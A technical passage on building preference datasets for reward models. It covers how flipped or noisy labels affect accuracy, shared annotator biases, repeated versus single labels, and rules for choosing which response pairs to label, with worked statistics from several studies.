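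The percentages make the reward models look more robust than they are, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. If peak accuracy is 70%, a model that has learned nothing still reaches 50/70 = 71% of the peak. The better measure is the share of accuracy above 50% that a model retains, which depends on the peak.

| Peak accuracy | Share of the peak kept by guessing | Above-chance accuracy kept in the worst result | Above-chance accuracy kept in the best result |
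|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 9% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 26% | 84% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 88% |

The median of the 16 results is 93% of the peak. For a peak of 70%, that means the reward model kept about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy. This is still impressive, because if two annotators agreed 72% of the time before the flipping, their labels would agree only 53.5% of the time afterwards.

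The paper doesn't say whether the held-out labels were flipped too, but the results suggest they weren't. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score only 58% against held-out labels with 30% flipped, or 83% of its peak, and 15 of the 16 results are higher than that.

Redundancy in the datasets probably explains much of this tolerance for flipped labels. Flipping 30% of labels multiplies the average signal by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the flipped dataset should be worth about as much as 0.4² = 16% of the original. Shen and colleagues also trained on parts of each dataset and found that some, such as HH-RLHF (Anthropic's assistant data), needed only 10–25% of their comparisons to exceed 95% of full accuracy. Flipping 30% of labels should therefore lower accuracy by only about 5% of its peak. UltraFeedback and LMSYS came close to this, keeping 92–95% of peak accuracy, but HH-RLHF did worse, keeping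 between 78.9% and 92.7%. A small project without redundant data would probably lose more accuracy from the same share of flipped labels.

Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between scores. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise. For example, if 95% of annotators prefer a response, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves only 68% in its favour, and the score gap that fits the labels falls from 2.9 to 0.75. The smaller gap doesn't change pairwise accuracy, but it does change the policy's reward. With the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, training would push the policy less strongly towards better responses.

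### What counts as corruption

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report a drop in accuracy that looks milder. They developed a reward model for graded preferences, which learns how large a score gap corresponds to "slightly better", "better" and so on. They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose annotators used seven levels from −3 to +3. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original training labels and 80.4% when they corrupted 25% of them.

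Corrupting a label in this experiment means redrawing it at random from the seven levels. Three levels favour the originally preferred response, three favour the other, and one is a tie. Corrupting 25% of labels therefore reverses only about 11% of preferences (25% × 3/7), so it is a much milder test than reversing 25% of them.

| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
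|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 9% |

Redrawn labels carry no signal on average, so a dataset with 75% of its labels redrawn should be worth about 0.25² = 6% of the original, or about 540 of HelpSteer2's 8,677 training comparisons. The reward model still kept 65% of its above-chance accuracy, which suggests that a modern language model needs few reliable comparisons to do fairly well on this benchmark.

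The drop in accuracy with 25% of labels redrawn may be partly due to chance. In a second set of runs, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% and was highest when every label had been moved. Accuracy can evidently vary by almost four points without much damage to the labels. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the model scored about the same with 25% of labels redrawn (65.5%) as with none redrawn (65.4%).

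### Errors that annotators share

Both experiments added random errors, which tend to cancel out. When most annotators make the same error, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose the shorter of two summaries is better, but 60% of annotators choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. A single label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three labels 65%, the majority of 25 labels 85%, and the majority of 101 labels 98%.

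If annotators across a dataset give longer responses extra credit, more labels will help the reward model estimate that credit more precisely, and the policy will learn to write longer responses. Stiennon and colleagues found that their policies learned to write longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the difference in human preference between their 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the model trained only to imitate summaries. Controlling for length reduced how often annotators preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones by about five points, to about 65%. They note that a longer summary may be better if coverage matters more than brevity. A preference for length is therefore a bias only if annotators value length more than the team intends.

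Afsharrad and colleagues' one-level shifts were equally likely to move each label in either direction, so these errors cancel out as well. The results therefore do not show that a reward model can tolerate a shared bias, although the researchers call this noise "systematic" and say it represents annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference.

Agreement between annotators cannot reveal such a bias either. If every annotator always chose the longer response, they would agree 100% of the time and the multiplier would be 1, but the reward model would learn nothing except length. A check needs a second group with a better claim to know the intended standard, such as the researchers who defined the task. If both groups make only random errors around the same standard, then

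κ between the groups ≈ √(κ within the first group × κ within the second)

Suppose annotators agree with each other 80% of the time (κ = 0.6), and researchers agree with each other equally often. If both groups apply the same standard, an annotator and a researcher should also agree about 80% of the time. If they agree only 65% of the time, the annotators are probably consistently applying a different standard from the researchers, although the two groups could also differ in which comparisons they find difficult.

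The summarisation project passes this test. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73%, which predicts 72.5% agreement between the groups. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the between-group agreement at 73% ± 3% for the reward model's training data. In the earlier OpenAI project, however, they report that annotators rated the final summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

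Some shared biases are easy to turn into random errors. If annotators tend to choose whichever response appears first, shuffling the order makes this habit favour each response equally often. Shuffling can't fix a length bias, but a team can pair responses of similar length or tell annotators how to weigh length. Shared standards may also change during a project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators compare summaries from their imitation-trained model with human-written ones in most batches, and found that the rate at which they preferred each stayed fairly constant.

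### Three labels on one comparison, or one on each of three

A team with money for three more labels can put all three on one comparison and take the majority label, or label three comparisons once each. If annotators are right 83% of the time, a majority of three is right 92% of the time, but the team gets one labeled comparison instead of three.

By the earlier arithmetic, a label that is right with probability q is worth (2q − 1)² perfectly reliable labels. A label that is right 83% of the time is therefore worth 0.44, and three of them on separate comparisons are worth about 1.3. If all three are on the same comparison, their majority verdict is right about 92% of the time and is worth about 0.72. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises this only to 0.75. No number of labels on one comparison can be worth more than 1 by this measure, because they can only settle which of the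 same two responses is better.

| Agreement rate | One annotator is right | A majority of three is right | Value of three separate labels | Value of one majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 72% | 83% | 92% | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 2.40 | 0.97 |

Three separate labels are worth more at every level of agreement, although their advantage is smallest when agreement is low.

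The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing new comparisons. That cost is close to zero when a language model can write two more responses in seconds, but higher if an expert has to write each prompt or gather documents. At 72% agreement, repeated labels are better value when preparing a new comparison costs more than about twice as much as labelling it. They also make sense when the supply of comparisons is fixed, or when the aim is to measure agreement or build a reliable held-out set.

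Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label per comparison for most of their training data because they wanted to label as many comparisons as possible. They did so even though taking the majority of three labels had raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Given that five-point rise, much of the disagreement was probably error that averages out. If annotators and researchers were each right 83% of the time on every comparison, a majority vote of three annotators would match a researcher 78% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a majority vote would still match a researcher only 72% of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case. However, the paper gives no margin of error for the 77%, and a difference of a few points would change this conclusion.

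### Filtering out unreliable labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding the labels they trusted least generally made their reward model less accurate. Their annotators had marked how confident they were in each choice. For each annotator, the researchers found the confidence level above which the annotator's labels should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but keeping them was still better than leaving them out. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

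Adding a weaker label to a large pool lowers the average signal per label but increases the number of labels. The two effects balance when the weaker label's accuracy is half as far above 50% as that of the others. In the summarisation project, annotators matched researchers about 73% of the time, or 23 points above chance, so by this rule a label was worth adding if it had more than a 61.5% chance of matching. Even on the hardest comparisons, the least proficient annotators matched them about 65% of the time.

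Filtering out low-confidence labels can also distort the reward model's scores. These labels come disproportionately from comparisons between similar responses, where annotators disagree. Without them, the remaining labels overstate how much people agree, and the reward model will learn score gaps that are too wide. Stiennon and colleagues restricted their validation set to high-confidence labels when choosing between reward models, but they used those labels to evaluate the models rather than train them.

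It is safer to remove comparisons that are faulty in themselves. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some comparisons in HH-RLHF have an empty response and others have two identical responses. A reward model learns nothing from an identical pair because it gives both responses the same score, whatever its weights. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge every pair four times, dropped the pairs on which its verdicts split evenly, and replaced the human labels on the rest with GPT-4's. This makes the labels more consistent, but any bias in GPT-4's judgements then affects the whole dataset.

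In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested selecting training pairs by how much people agreed on them. Participants watched pairs of videos of a simulated two-legged figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority verdict became the label. After removing 27 pairs that most people could not judge, the researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They then trained a policy with each reward model and scored its performance on a scale where a policy trained on the task's true reward scores 1.

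| Pairs used to train the reward model | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Randomly selected pairs beat high-agreement pairs on two tasks and were within a standard deviation of them on the third. The pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three. This is probably because people agree most on obvious comparisons, so selecting for agreement leaves out the finer distinctions a policy also needs.

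The tasks resemble language only loosely. A walking figure can be good or bad in far fewer ways than a written answer, and the researchers had a formula for the true reward. Each reward model learned from only 100 pairs, and the high-agreement and low-agreement sets shared 27 of them. Most importantly, taking the majority of 50 votes removes most random error. Even if only 60% of people prefer one video, the majority will favour it about 90% of the time. A language project that collects one label per comparison would get the less popular verdict on such a pair 40% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which pairs are informative than about how much label noise a reward model can tolerate.

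### When low agreement should stop a project

A pilot with three labels on each of 300 comparisons measures agreement to within about 3 percentage points when true agreement is 50%. If measured agreement is below about 53%, the annotators may have no common preference, and the team should find out why agreement is so low before buying labels in bulk.

When agreement is between 53% and 60%, the labels probably contain something to learn, but the multiplier ranges from 17 at 53% to 5 at 60%. It is also hard to estimate. A pilot result of 55% has a margin of ±3.5 points, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 6 to 33. Pausing to improve the task is likely to be cheaper than continuing. If better instructions or more varied responses raised agreement from 55% to 65%, a project that needed the equivalent of 10,000 consistent labels would have to buy 33,000 labels instead of 100,000.

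How long the team pauses buying labels depends on why annotators disagree. If most disagreements are over responses that are nearly tied, the team only needs pairs of responses that differ more. If annotators' tastes differ, the team has to decide whose preferences the reward model should represent before it buys more labels.

When annotators agree more than 60% of the time, the experiments with corrupted labels give little reason to stop collecting labels, and whether to raise agreement further depends on cost. Raising it from 72% to 80% reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter, which may or may not save enough money to cover the extra annotator training. But a project should stop collecting labels at any level of agreement, even 90%, if its annotators match the intended standard much less often than they match each other.

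## How hard should the comparisons be, and who or what should choose them?

Annotators agree more often on obvious comparisons, so a team could raise its agreement rate by choosing pairs in which one response is much worse. Whether that would improve the reward model depends on how much it learns from easy comparisons and from hard ones. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an extreme example of each. Given two summaries of a post about dating a married man, all 22 annotators chose the same one. They split 11–11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip.

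Another label on an easy pair would barely change a reward model that already ranks it correctly, while a single label on a very close pair is essentially random. The most useful comparisons are of intermediate difficulty, and we can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how difficult they should be.

### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose a summary's score depends only on how many of the post's main points it covers, and each point adds w, which the reward model has to learn from labels. If one summary covers d more points than another, its score is wd higher, and a share p = σ(wd) of annotators prefer it.

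The push that each label gives to w, which is the slope of its log-probability with respect to w, is d(1 − p) if the annotator picks the fuller summary and −dp if the annotator picks the other. At the true value of w these pushes average zero, and their average square is

p × d²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × d²p² = p(1 − p)d²

This quantity is the Fisher information of the comparison. The more of it a set of labels contains, the more precisely the labels determine w. After n labels on comparisons of the same kind, the standard error of w is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)d²). The table shows the results when each point is worth 0.8.

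| Extra points covered (d) | Score gap | Annotators who prefer the fuller summary | p(1 − p) | Information about w | Standard error of w after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.214 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.140 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

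A comparison gives the most information about w when about 92% of annotators would choose the same response. (If z is the score gap, the peak is where z × tanh(z/2) = 2, which gives z = 2.4.) Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on such a comparison 85% of the time, well above the 72% typical of preference projects.

The 92% target is only rough, because the calculation assumes that annotators never slip. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the peak moves to a gap of about 2, where 84% of labels favour the fuller summary. Very obvious pairs lose the most information. At a gap of 4, a comparison carries 64% of the peak information without slips but only 24% with them, because a rare vote for the worse summary could easily be a mistake.

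The best gap also depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants to know which of two particular responses is better, it is estimating the gap itself, and the information is p(1 − p), which is highest at a tie. Suppose responses A and B are about equally good, and C scores 4 lower than both. Estimating the gap between A and B by comparing each with C would take about 57 times as many labels as comparing A with B directly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) make the same point in *Reviving The Classics* with the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

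Even so, settling a close comparison takes many labels. Each label is informative, but the difference to be detected is small. About 23 labels are enough to distinguish a 69–31 split from an even one, while a 55–45 split takes about 380.

A set made only of ties fails because real responses differ in many features at once. Suppose one summary covers an extra point but is 40 words longer, and annotators split evenly. The split shows that the benefit of the extra point roughly offsets the drawback of the extra length, but not whether either matters much. A reward model that gave both features zero weight would also predict an even split, so if every comparison were a tie, it would fit the labels perfectly.

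If a pair is obvious because one summary is better in every respect, the label doesn't show which respect mattered, and a reward model can predict the label from whatever difference is easiest to detect. A useful set therefore needs both clear differences, which show that a feature matters, and close calls, which show how features trade off.

### Four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor tested this mixture on the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, which contains 64,832 human judgements of summaries. They kept the comparisons that more than one annotator had labelled and built four training sets of 2,000:

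- the comparisons with the highest agreement and the most labels;
- those with the lowest agreement and the most labels;
- a spread that reproduced the range of agreement rates in the original data;
- a random sample.

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the spread improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set learned more slowly and finished clearly behind the other three.

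Gooding and Mansoor plotted the accuracies as curves but gave no exact numbers or margins of error, and they reported no repeat runs. With 1,267 test comparisons, a model that is right about 70% of the time has a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 points. The margin on the difference between two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 20% of the comparisons, the margin is also about ±2.5 points. A lead of one or two points for the spread sample over the random one could therefore be luck. Accuracy would also vary if the same model were retrained on the same data.

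There is also little reason to expect a difference between those two sets. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement rates as the spread, because so few comparisons had repeated labels.

Their second test used summaries of news articles that experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows how well each reward model's ranking matched the experts', measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages are calculated from the four published figures.

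| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The lowest-agreement set came last on all four qualities, so its poor accuracy is unlikely to be chance. The random sample did best on average. The spread set came first on coherence and relevance, but its correlation on consistency was only 0.35, about half the random sample's. These two sets have nearly the same mix of agreement and should not differ so much, so the correlations are probably very noisy.

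The researchers also used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy and scored the results with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Scores were highest with the spread of agreement levels and lowest with the lowest-agreement set. The highest-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. This is weak evidence about quality because ROUGE tracks human choices poorly.

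The experiment gives good reason to avoid a training set made up of comparisons between nearly equal responses, but much less reason to construct a range of difficulty when a random sample already contains one.

### Choosing pairs with large gaps

Researchers have since proposed conflicting rules for choosing comparisons. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend removing comparisons in which neither response is clearly better. They train a first reward model on all the data, use it to score both responses in every comparison, discard the comparisons whose score gap is below a threshold, and train a new reward model on the rest.

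They tested the filter on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's assistant data, using three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and compared it with random subsets. To check that the gaps were meaningful, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of the comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the comparisons in the fifth with the largest gaps. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it did so on fewer than 40%, and nearly 40% split 9–3 or closer.

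Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both the trained policies and the reward models' "calibrated accuracy". Calibrated accuracy is the score gap passed through the logistic function, so a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can raise it just by doubling all its scores. Training without close calls tends to widen the gaps, so calibrated accuracy would probably rise even if the reward model were no better at picking the preferred response.

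Their theoretical argument is incomplete too. They start from the fact that most datasets have one label per comparison. If 70% of annotators would choose response A, an ideal loss would weight the two verdicts 70–30, but a single label puts all the weight on one of them. For a comparison whose label follows the majority, the squared error this causes is

(1 − p)² × (score gap)²

Lin and colleagues conclude from the first factor that p should be high and uniform, but the second factor is zero at a tie. The product is largest when annotators split 78–22 and shrinks as the split moves toward a tie or toward unanimity, so the formula by itself gives no reason to prefer obvious pairs to evenly split ones.

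*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for large gaps. Its method chooses the responses before anyone labels them. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response. A group of small neural networks then scores every response, and the spread of their scores indicates how uncertain each score is. A selection rule picks two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the small networks learn from that judgment before the next batch.

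One of the two new rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. Suppose three responses have these scores.

| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Highest plausible score | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | ±0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | ±1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.8 | ±0.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

A and C have the largest estimated gap, 1.8, and could be at most 2.3 apart. B and C could be 2.6 apart, because B could score as high as 1.5 and C as low as −1.1. DeltaUCB therefore chooses B and C, and the label also helps to establish how good B is. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws random scores from the plausible range and pairs a response that comes out highest with one that comes out lowest.

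Melikidze and colleagues compared the rules on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on each resulting set and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The figures below are improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

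| How the rule picks two responses | Reward model | Policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same small model and large model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

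The researchers treat differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as meaningful. By that standard, DeltaUCB and DRTS both beat random selection. Pairing two likely winners did worse than random selection for both reward models and policies, apparently because it produced many comparisons between two strong answers.

The bottom row shows that a large quality gap between responses is not enough to produce a good reward model. Pairing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family almost guarantees a difference in quality, and it produced the best policies but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every comparison came from the same two models.

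Selection also saved much less data for reward models than for policies. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 chosen at random. A reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons, roughly a third fewer, to match one trained on a full set chosen without active selection. A language model provided all the labels, so the experiment does not show how human errors and disagreements would change the ranking of the rules.

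### Choosing close calls

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Zhao and Jun argue for the opposite approach, collecting labels for pairs where the better response is still uncertain. They aim to maximize pairwise accuracy, and once it is clear which response is better, estimating the gap more precisely cannot improve that accuracy.

For every unlabelled pair, their rule subtracts the estimated score gap from its margin of error. It then selects the pair with the largest result for labelling.

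| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | ±2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | ±0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | ±0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule based only on uncertainty would select pair 1, even though its gap is almost certainly between 1 and 5 and we therefore know the winner. A rule based only on the smallest gap would select pair 3. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2, where the winner is unknown and the estimate is still imprecise.

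They work out the advantage for an artificial case with d independent features and one pair per feature. One pair has a small gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that ignores gap size keeps labelling every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling each pair once it is settled, which takes on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

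In real data, however, features overlap and a label on one pair gives information about others. Zhao and Jun tested the rule on HH-RLHF, using the original human labels. They kept the language model fixed, trained only the final layer, which produces the score, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, accuracy was higher with their rule than with random selection or any of four other rules.

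They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured their method over all five baselines, but some confidence intervals included zero. The advantage was smaller over D-optimal design, a rule for choosing varied comparisons.

The accuracy curves help explain why studies reach different conclusions. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps did poorly at first but almost caught up with the new method by the end. Close pairs seem to become worth labelling only after the reward model has learned the main features, because before that its estimate of which pairs are close is unreliable.

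### Choosing moderate gaps and varied content

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. *Reviving The Classics* applies it to reward models and combines both parts of the Fisher information, p(1 − p) and the difference in features. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labels collected so far.
2. For every candidate response, record the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. These are the response's features.
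3. For every candidate pair, calculate the difference in features and the predicted p.
4. Choose the batch of pairs that together carry the most information about the final layer's weights.
5. Collect the labels, retrain the whole reward model and repeat.

With many features, the information from a batch is a matrix, and step 4 looks for the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. This favours variety, as a small example shows. Suppose a team can buy 20 labels, and each carries 0.2 units of information about one of two features. If the team divides the labels equally between the features, the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4. If 19 labels concern the first feature, the determinant is 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.76, and if all 20 do, it is zero. Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the method calculates how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the full pool and picks the pairs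 that contribute most.

The tests used prompts from HH-RLHF, with ten responses per prompt from language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, eight selection rules each chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000. One rule explored closely matched pairs almost at random, and another looked for the largest score gaps. Reward models trained on D-optimal pairs ranked 500 new responses per prompt more accurately than the others and were better at finding the best response. Their results also varied less across the five repetitions. Smaller batches worked better because the reward model could update its estimates of p more often.

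*Reviving The Classics* shows the gains only as curves, and all its labels came from an existing reward model, which may be a much more consistent annotator than a person. It also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient in most cases, but a person might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre apology.

Selecting pairs only for differences in their text has shown smaller benefits. Shen and colleagues, who ran the label-flipping experiments above, also trained reward models on pairs whose responses had dissimilar numerical representations in a language model. They compared these with reward models trained on random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often helped a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Larger models may already represent text well enough to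 learn from more similar responses.

### Whose gap?

Some of the conflict arises because researchers measure the gap between two responses in different ways. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that some rules select pairs with large gaps according to an outside reward model, while others select pairs with small gaps according to the policy being trained. A pair can satisfy both if the outside reward model scores the two responses very differently and the policy has not yet learned that difference.

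Their own measure therefore subtracts the policy's gap from the outside reward model's gap, ignoring which response each prefers. If the reward model's gap is 5 and the policy's is 1, the pair scores 4 and is worth training on. If both gaps are 5, the pair scores zero because the policy has already learned the difference. When they used the measure to choose 40% of a dataset for training two policies, it beat random selection and both of the simpler rules.

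Huang and colleagues developed the measure for policies, with labels from a reward model, so it has not been shown to work for training reward models on human labels. The principle should still carry over. A team training a reward model wants comparisons that people find fairly clear but that the current reward model cannot clearly separate. A small gap between the reward model's scores is not enough to identify these comparisons, because the responses may be close or the reward model may have missed the difference. A few human labels on a sample of small-gap pairs would help distinguish the two cases.

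### Is choosing better than chance?

The clearest evidence against elaborate selection comes from online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses and learns from labels on them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active rule while training four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The active rule first picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap according to the policy. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and each experiment ran three times.

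The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. These are three of them.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
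| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |

Active selection took 181 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection is hard to justify when the policy already produces varied responses and starts with strong abilities.

Active selection appeared to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the weakest judge, random selection lowered its average score on general-ability tests by 12.4 points, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4. The three random-selection runs behind that average differed widely, and some collapsed. But active selection was not reliably safer. With the same judge on general instructions, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1.

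The study tested only one active selection rule, and a poor one by Huang and colleagues' reasoning. When the policy puts a large gap between two responses, it already tells them apart and may have little left to learn from the label. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against selection in general. They also come from policies trained with DPO, not from reward models.

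Differences in the candidate pools may explain why selection helped in ActiveUltraFeedback but not in the study by Oh and colleagues. ActiveUltraFeedback used responses from 30 models of very different ability. Oh and colleagues drew all the responses to a prompt from a single policy, so a selection rule had less variety to choose from.

The Fisher information gives a rough idea of how much a pool's variety matters. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0, 0.8, 2.4 and 6. These pairs carry 0%, 31%, 100% and 20% of the maximum information a pair can give about a feature's weight, an average of 38%. Choosing only the pairs with a gap of 2.4 would make each label about 2.6 times as informative. In a pool with equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 4, the average is already 82%, so the same choice would make each label only about 1.2 times as informative. A project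 of 10,000 labels would then need about 1,700 fewer. A real selection rule has to estimate the gaps, so it would save fewer labels than this.

Selection should therefore be worthwhile when candidate pairs are plentiful and vary widely, and each label is expensive. A few minutes of computing per batch matters little if doctors or lawyers label the batch, but it can cost more than it saves when a language model supplies the labels. Selection should be least worthwhile when one policy writes all the responses, when labels are cheap, or when the team plans to label most of the pool anyway.

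The simplest way to select comparisons needs no model. A team can discard identical or empty responses and pairs that the pilot shows to be trivially easy, then sample at random from the rest. A more elaborate rule should have to beat this baseline in a small trial where both methods get the same number of labels and are tested on a randomly chosen held-out set.

Even when a rule wins the trial, the team should keep choosing some comparisons at random, because a rule that relies on the reward model's predictions can miss the model's confident mistakes. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that longer answers are always better, and predicts a probability of p = 0.98 that a long answer will be preferred to a short one. Then p(1 − p) is only about 0.02, so a rule based on Fisher information will tend to skip the pairs that would expose the mistake. Random comparisons also give a fair estimate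 of the agreement rate, which selected comparisons would distort.

### Close in quality, or hard to judge

All these rules treat difficulty as a single scale, but annotators may split on a comparison for two different reasons. The responses may be about equally good, like the two road-trip summaries, or one may be clearly better in a way that takes skill to recognise. For example, a sign error might make one of two solutions to a physics problem wrong. A physicist would see the error at once, while other annotators might choose by style and split evenly.

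A reward model should give the road-trip summaries similar scores because they are about equally good. But one physics solution is much better than the other, and if the model learns that they are about equal, it will reward wrong answers.

Experts can label a sample of the comparisons on which the regular annotators disagree. If the experts also disagree, the responses are probably close in quality. If the experts agree with each other, say, 85% of the time, the comparisons required skill that the regular annotators lacked. The experts should label independently.

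A rough calculation shows how much such skill is worth. Suppose 92% of experts would choose the better response, which corresponds to a gap of 2.4. If regular annotators perceive only a quarter of that gap, or 0.6, 65% of them choose correctly. An expert's label then carries about 5.3 times as much information, because the square of the perceived gap is 16 times as large and p(1 − p) is a third as large. It would be worth paying the expert up to five times as much per label. But if most regular annotators prefer the wrong answer, no number of their labels can replace the expert's.

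Automatic selection can make matters worse when comparisons take skill to judge. A rule that selects dissimilar text could skip the two physics solutions because they are almost identical. A rule that selects large gaps depends on how accurately the gap is estimated. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the language model being trained preferred the correct one by 5.5. Selecting by the reward model's gap alone would have treated this error as especially useful training data. Their measure subtracts one gap from the other, which gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3.

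Gooding and Mansoor suggest a similar division of work. They say human labels are most useful for qualities such as factual correctness, while others, such as grammatical errors, are easy to label with confidence. Developers can produce obvious comparisons automatically, for instance by adding grammatical errors to a good summary, and label them without an annotator. That leaves more of the budget for comparisons that need human judgement, which helps only if the annotators are able to judge them.

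## Which prompts and responses must the data cover?

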